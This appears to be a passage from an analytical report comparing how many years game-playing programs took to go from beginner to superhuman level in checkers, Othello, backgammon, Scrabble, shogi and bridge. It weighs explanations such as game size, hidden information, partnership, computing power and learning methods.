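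| Bridge, bidding | before 1997, early complete programs | by 1997, just below an average club player | uncertain, tests used other programs | none | open, no match against top pairs | at least 29 |

Othello's starting date is the vaguest. The modern game went on sale in Japan in 1973, and by 1980 a program could win a game against the world champion, so programs probably passed beginner level between those years.

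Othello programs probably became superhuman after the 1980s, although some people thought highly of IAGO and BILL. Before the Murakami match, Buro ran BILL on a 1997 computer against versions of Logistello. BILL searched 8 or 9 ply but was only about as strong as Logistello searching 3, a level Buro considered mediocre by the human standards of the day. He thought that either people had improved a lot since BILL's time or researchers had overestimated the early programs. If people had improved, BILL might still have been better than the players of 1989, but one win over Rose isn't enough evidence of that.

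Scrabble has the widest range of possible crossing times because it is so unclear when the crossing ended. Maven lost two games to Adam Logan in 1997. In March 1998 it beat a team of the world champion, Joel Sherman, and the runner-up, Matt Graham, 6–3, and that July it beat Logan 9–5. Maven won 15 of these 25 games in total, and a program no better than its opponents would do at least that well 21% of the time.

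An analysis of the 1998 Logan match favors the early date more strongly. Maven lost 9 points a game to mistakes, while Logan lost 40. But a program judged the plays, and that may have favored Maven. By contrast, the developer of Macondo thinks up to five people could still beat its strongest version over 100 games. If so, programs have not quite finished the crossing, and the upper limit should be more than 49 years.

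For bridge, 29 years is a minimum, because programs must have passed beginner level before 1997.

### Other ways of counting

Some of these figures change a great deal if the crossings are measured by different rules. Each range below uses the dates in the first table. The last column leaves out 15 idle years in checkers and, in backgammon, about seven idle years between Berliner's program and Tesauro's first networks.

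| Game | Beginner to superhuman | First program to superhuman | Beginner to first win over a champion | Beginner to superhuman, active years only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 37–40 | 45 | 33–36 | 22–25 |
| Othello | 13–24 | 13–24 | 0–7 | no long gap known |
| Backgammon | 16–24 | 21–24 | 0–5 | 9–17 |
| Scrabble | 15–49 | 21–49 | 13–19 | not estimated |
| Shogi | 31–43 | 42–43 | 32–43 | no long gap known |

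BKG beat Villa despite being the weaker player, and The Moor won only a single game against a champion. Counting these first wins as the end of each crossing would make backgammon and Othello look extremely quick, with both over by 1980. For backgammon, that is at least 16 years too early.

The shogi range hardly changes, because programs had probably already passed the best players when the Meijin first faced one. It falls to 25–36 years if we count Akara's 2010 win over the women's champion.

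Counting only active years shortens the checkers crossing the most, to about the length of Othello's. Shogi is then the only completed crossing that clearly took more than 30 years. However, the lengths of the idle periods are rough estimates.

A much more radical rule would count only one program's training time. AlphaZero started beating Elmo at shogi after two hours of training, according to Popular Science's *When it comes to board games, humans don’t stand a chance against AI*, so by this rule it crossed the whole human range within that time.

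*How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, an online discussion, rejects measuring a crossing by self-play time, because weak programs for chess and Go had existed for decades before AlphaZero. The discussion is about how long people would have between useful AI and dangerous AI. The opening post takes the long crossings in checkers, chess and Go as evidence against the idea that the weakest and strongest human thinkers are almost equally capable. But it concedes that self-play times might be the better guide to how quickly a future, more general system would pass people.

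Calendar time measures how long people took to find a method that worked and to build computers fast enough to run it, while training time measures how long the finished method takes to run on thousands of processors.

### Size, chance and hidden information

Checkers is the worst fit for the explanation that larger games take longer. If that were so, its crossing should have been among the quickest, but it took about twice as long as Othello's, even though Othello has far more positions and legal moves than checkers.

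Size is a better predictor of when the crossings ended. With chess and Go added, the five games of perfect information without dice, from smallest to largest, are checkers (where programs passed people in 1996), Othello (1993–1997), chess (2006), shogi (2016–2017) and Go (2017). The first two dates are too close to put in order, and so are the last two, so four of the 120 possible orders would match equally well, and chance alone would produce one of them about 3% of the time. This is suggestive, but it is easy to find a pattern like this after looking at the dates.

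Backgammon was one of the two quickest crossings, even though dice limit how far a program can look ahead. Dice may well have helped TD-Gammon by making self-play work on the computers of 1991, but Othello has no dice and took about as long.

Scrabble programs went from a 2,000-word vocabulary to beating most people in about six years, although they never saw the opponent's tiles. Hidden information therefore doesn't easily explain the slow progress in bridge, though it seems a natural reason. Tests with Macondo also showed that the hidden tiles in Scrabble matter less than one might expect.

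For comparison, AI in limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, took 18 years to go from better-than-average play in 1997 to superhuman play in 2015, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*. The full crossing from beginner level took longer than 18 years, but not obviously longer than in games where nothing is hidden.

### Having a partner

Bridge is the only one of the six games with a partner, and the only one in which programs are clearly still short of superhuman play. One example isn't enough to tell whether the partner or something else unusual about bridge explains the delay. Shogi fits the partner explanation worst, because it has no partner and still took at least 31 years, longer than the minimum for bridge so far.

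Bridge programs reached expert level in 1998 as declarer, who makes every decision alone, but they seem weakest at defending and bidding, where two players must cooperate. The rules, the cards and often the programmers are the same in all three, so this difference is better evidence than any comparison with shogi or Scrabble that the need to cooperate with a partner slowed progress in bridge.

The evidence still isn't conclusive, because bidding differs from declarer play in other ways, such as the small number of calls available. Nobody has tested programs as thoroughly at defense, either.

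### Computers and starting dates

The crossings in checkers, Othello and backgammon ended within about five years of each other, though work on checkers had started more than 20 years before the others. Most of the difference between checkers' 40 years and the others' 20 therefore comes from the starting dates. Samuel began so early that his program needed better computers than were available, while Berliner and Rosenbloom started after much of that improvement had happened.

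AI Index reports that the computation used in the largest AI training runs doubled about every two years before 2012. As a rough guide to computers in general, that rate gives a programmer starting in 1974 about 500 times as much computing power as one starting in 1956:

2^((1974 − 1956) / 2) = 2^9 = 512.

Computing power would have grown about a millionfold between 1956 and 1996. Not all of that growth was necessary, since Logistello beat Murakami on an ordinary PC, but no computer of the 1950s could have stored Chinook's endgame databases.

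The starting date explains the timing of the crossing least well in shogi. Takizawa's group wrote its first full program in 1974, the year Berliner began BKG, but shogi's crossing ended about 20 years later than backgammon's. Shogi's large number of legal moves and the difficulty of evaluating a position most likely caused the delay.

Computing power explains progress in bridge bidding least well. At the same rate of doubling, computers became about 180 times as powerful between 1997 and 2012, and they have improved greatly since, yet no program has beaten the best pairs. More power helps only if programmers know how to use it. The shogi programs that beat professionals in 2014 examined 3 or 4 million positions a second, far fewer than the 200 million Deep Blue examined in 1997.

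### Methods, effort and human opponents

A new learning method explains the timing in shogi better than faster processors do. In 2001 specialists expected champion-level shogi programs to be a few decades away, but they arrived in about 15 years. Most of the improvement came after the introduction of Bonanza's method of learning from professional games. TD-Gammon's self-play had a similar effect in backgammon.

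Checkers is the exception, because Samuel's program was already learning from its own play in the 1950s, yet Chinook later became the best player in the world with weights its programmers had set by hand. A good learning method can therefore shorten a crossing but isn't always necessary.

Effort also matters, as the idle years in checkers suggest, but it doesn't explain everything. Shogi took a long time even though dozens of programs competed every year, while Othello needed only a few small teams. Difficulty may also partly determine effort, because people keep working on a game until programs have clearly won.

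The strength of the human players might explain some of the remaining difference. Shogi's best players come from a large group of full-time professionals, so a program has to be very good to beat them all.

Checkers again fits worst, because Tinsley had almost no serious human rivals. His own skill did delay the end of the crossing, perhaps by as much as six years, since Chinook finished second only to him in the 1990 U.S. championship. Without that delay, the crossing would still have taken more than 30 years, despite the thin competition.

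### What six cases can show

The dates are too uncertain to give a precise average. For the five games other than bridge, the mean crossing time is 22 years using the shortest estimate for each game and 36 using the longest. Leaving out bridge also tends to bias the average downward, because the slowest crossings are the most likely to be unfinished.

There are also too few games to choose between nine explanations. Scrabble's range is too wide to rank, which leaves two slow crossings, checkers and shogi, and two quick ones, Othello and backgammon. There are only six ways to pick two games out of four:

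4! / (2! × 2!) = 6.

An explanation that marked two of the games as slow at random would therefore be right one time in six. If all nine explanations worked this way and were independent, the chance that at least one would match perfectly by luck is

1 − (5/6)^9 ≈ 81%.

Combining explanations makes the problem worse, because almost any two explanations with one exception each could together fit all four games. An early start and a large number of legal moves do so here, since the first can account for checkers and the second for shogi.

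The games are not independent cases either. Schaeffer, Buro and Tesauro read many of the same papers, used computers from the same few years and could copy each other's ideas. Maven, for example, used one of Berliner's search methods. A single improvement in hardware or search could bring several programs to superhuman play at once, so the six games provide less evidence than six independent cases would.

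A few cases can still refute a general claim. Checkers is a well-dated counterexample to the claim that programs always pass through the human range within a few years, under every rule except training time. One well-dated game would also be enough to refute the claim that dice or hidden tiles must make the crossing slow. Evidence from within a game is more useful than another comparison between games. For example, Hoki and Kaneko's experiments showed directly that training improved a shogi program when the amount of search was held constant.

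The six games are a poor basis for predicting how long programs will take at other tasks. AI Impacts concludes that crossings in narrow skills usually take decades, but warns that most of its examples are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently. In image classification, it found that programs took only three years to go from an untrained person's level to a trained one's.

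Recent language models have also improved quickly. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* estimates that on technical and scientific benchmarks, the best models passed average people in late 2022 and experts in the field in 2025. The gap between average people and experts is only part of the range that programs had to cross in checkers or shogi, which ran from beginner to the best person in the world.
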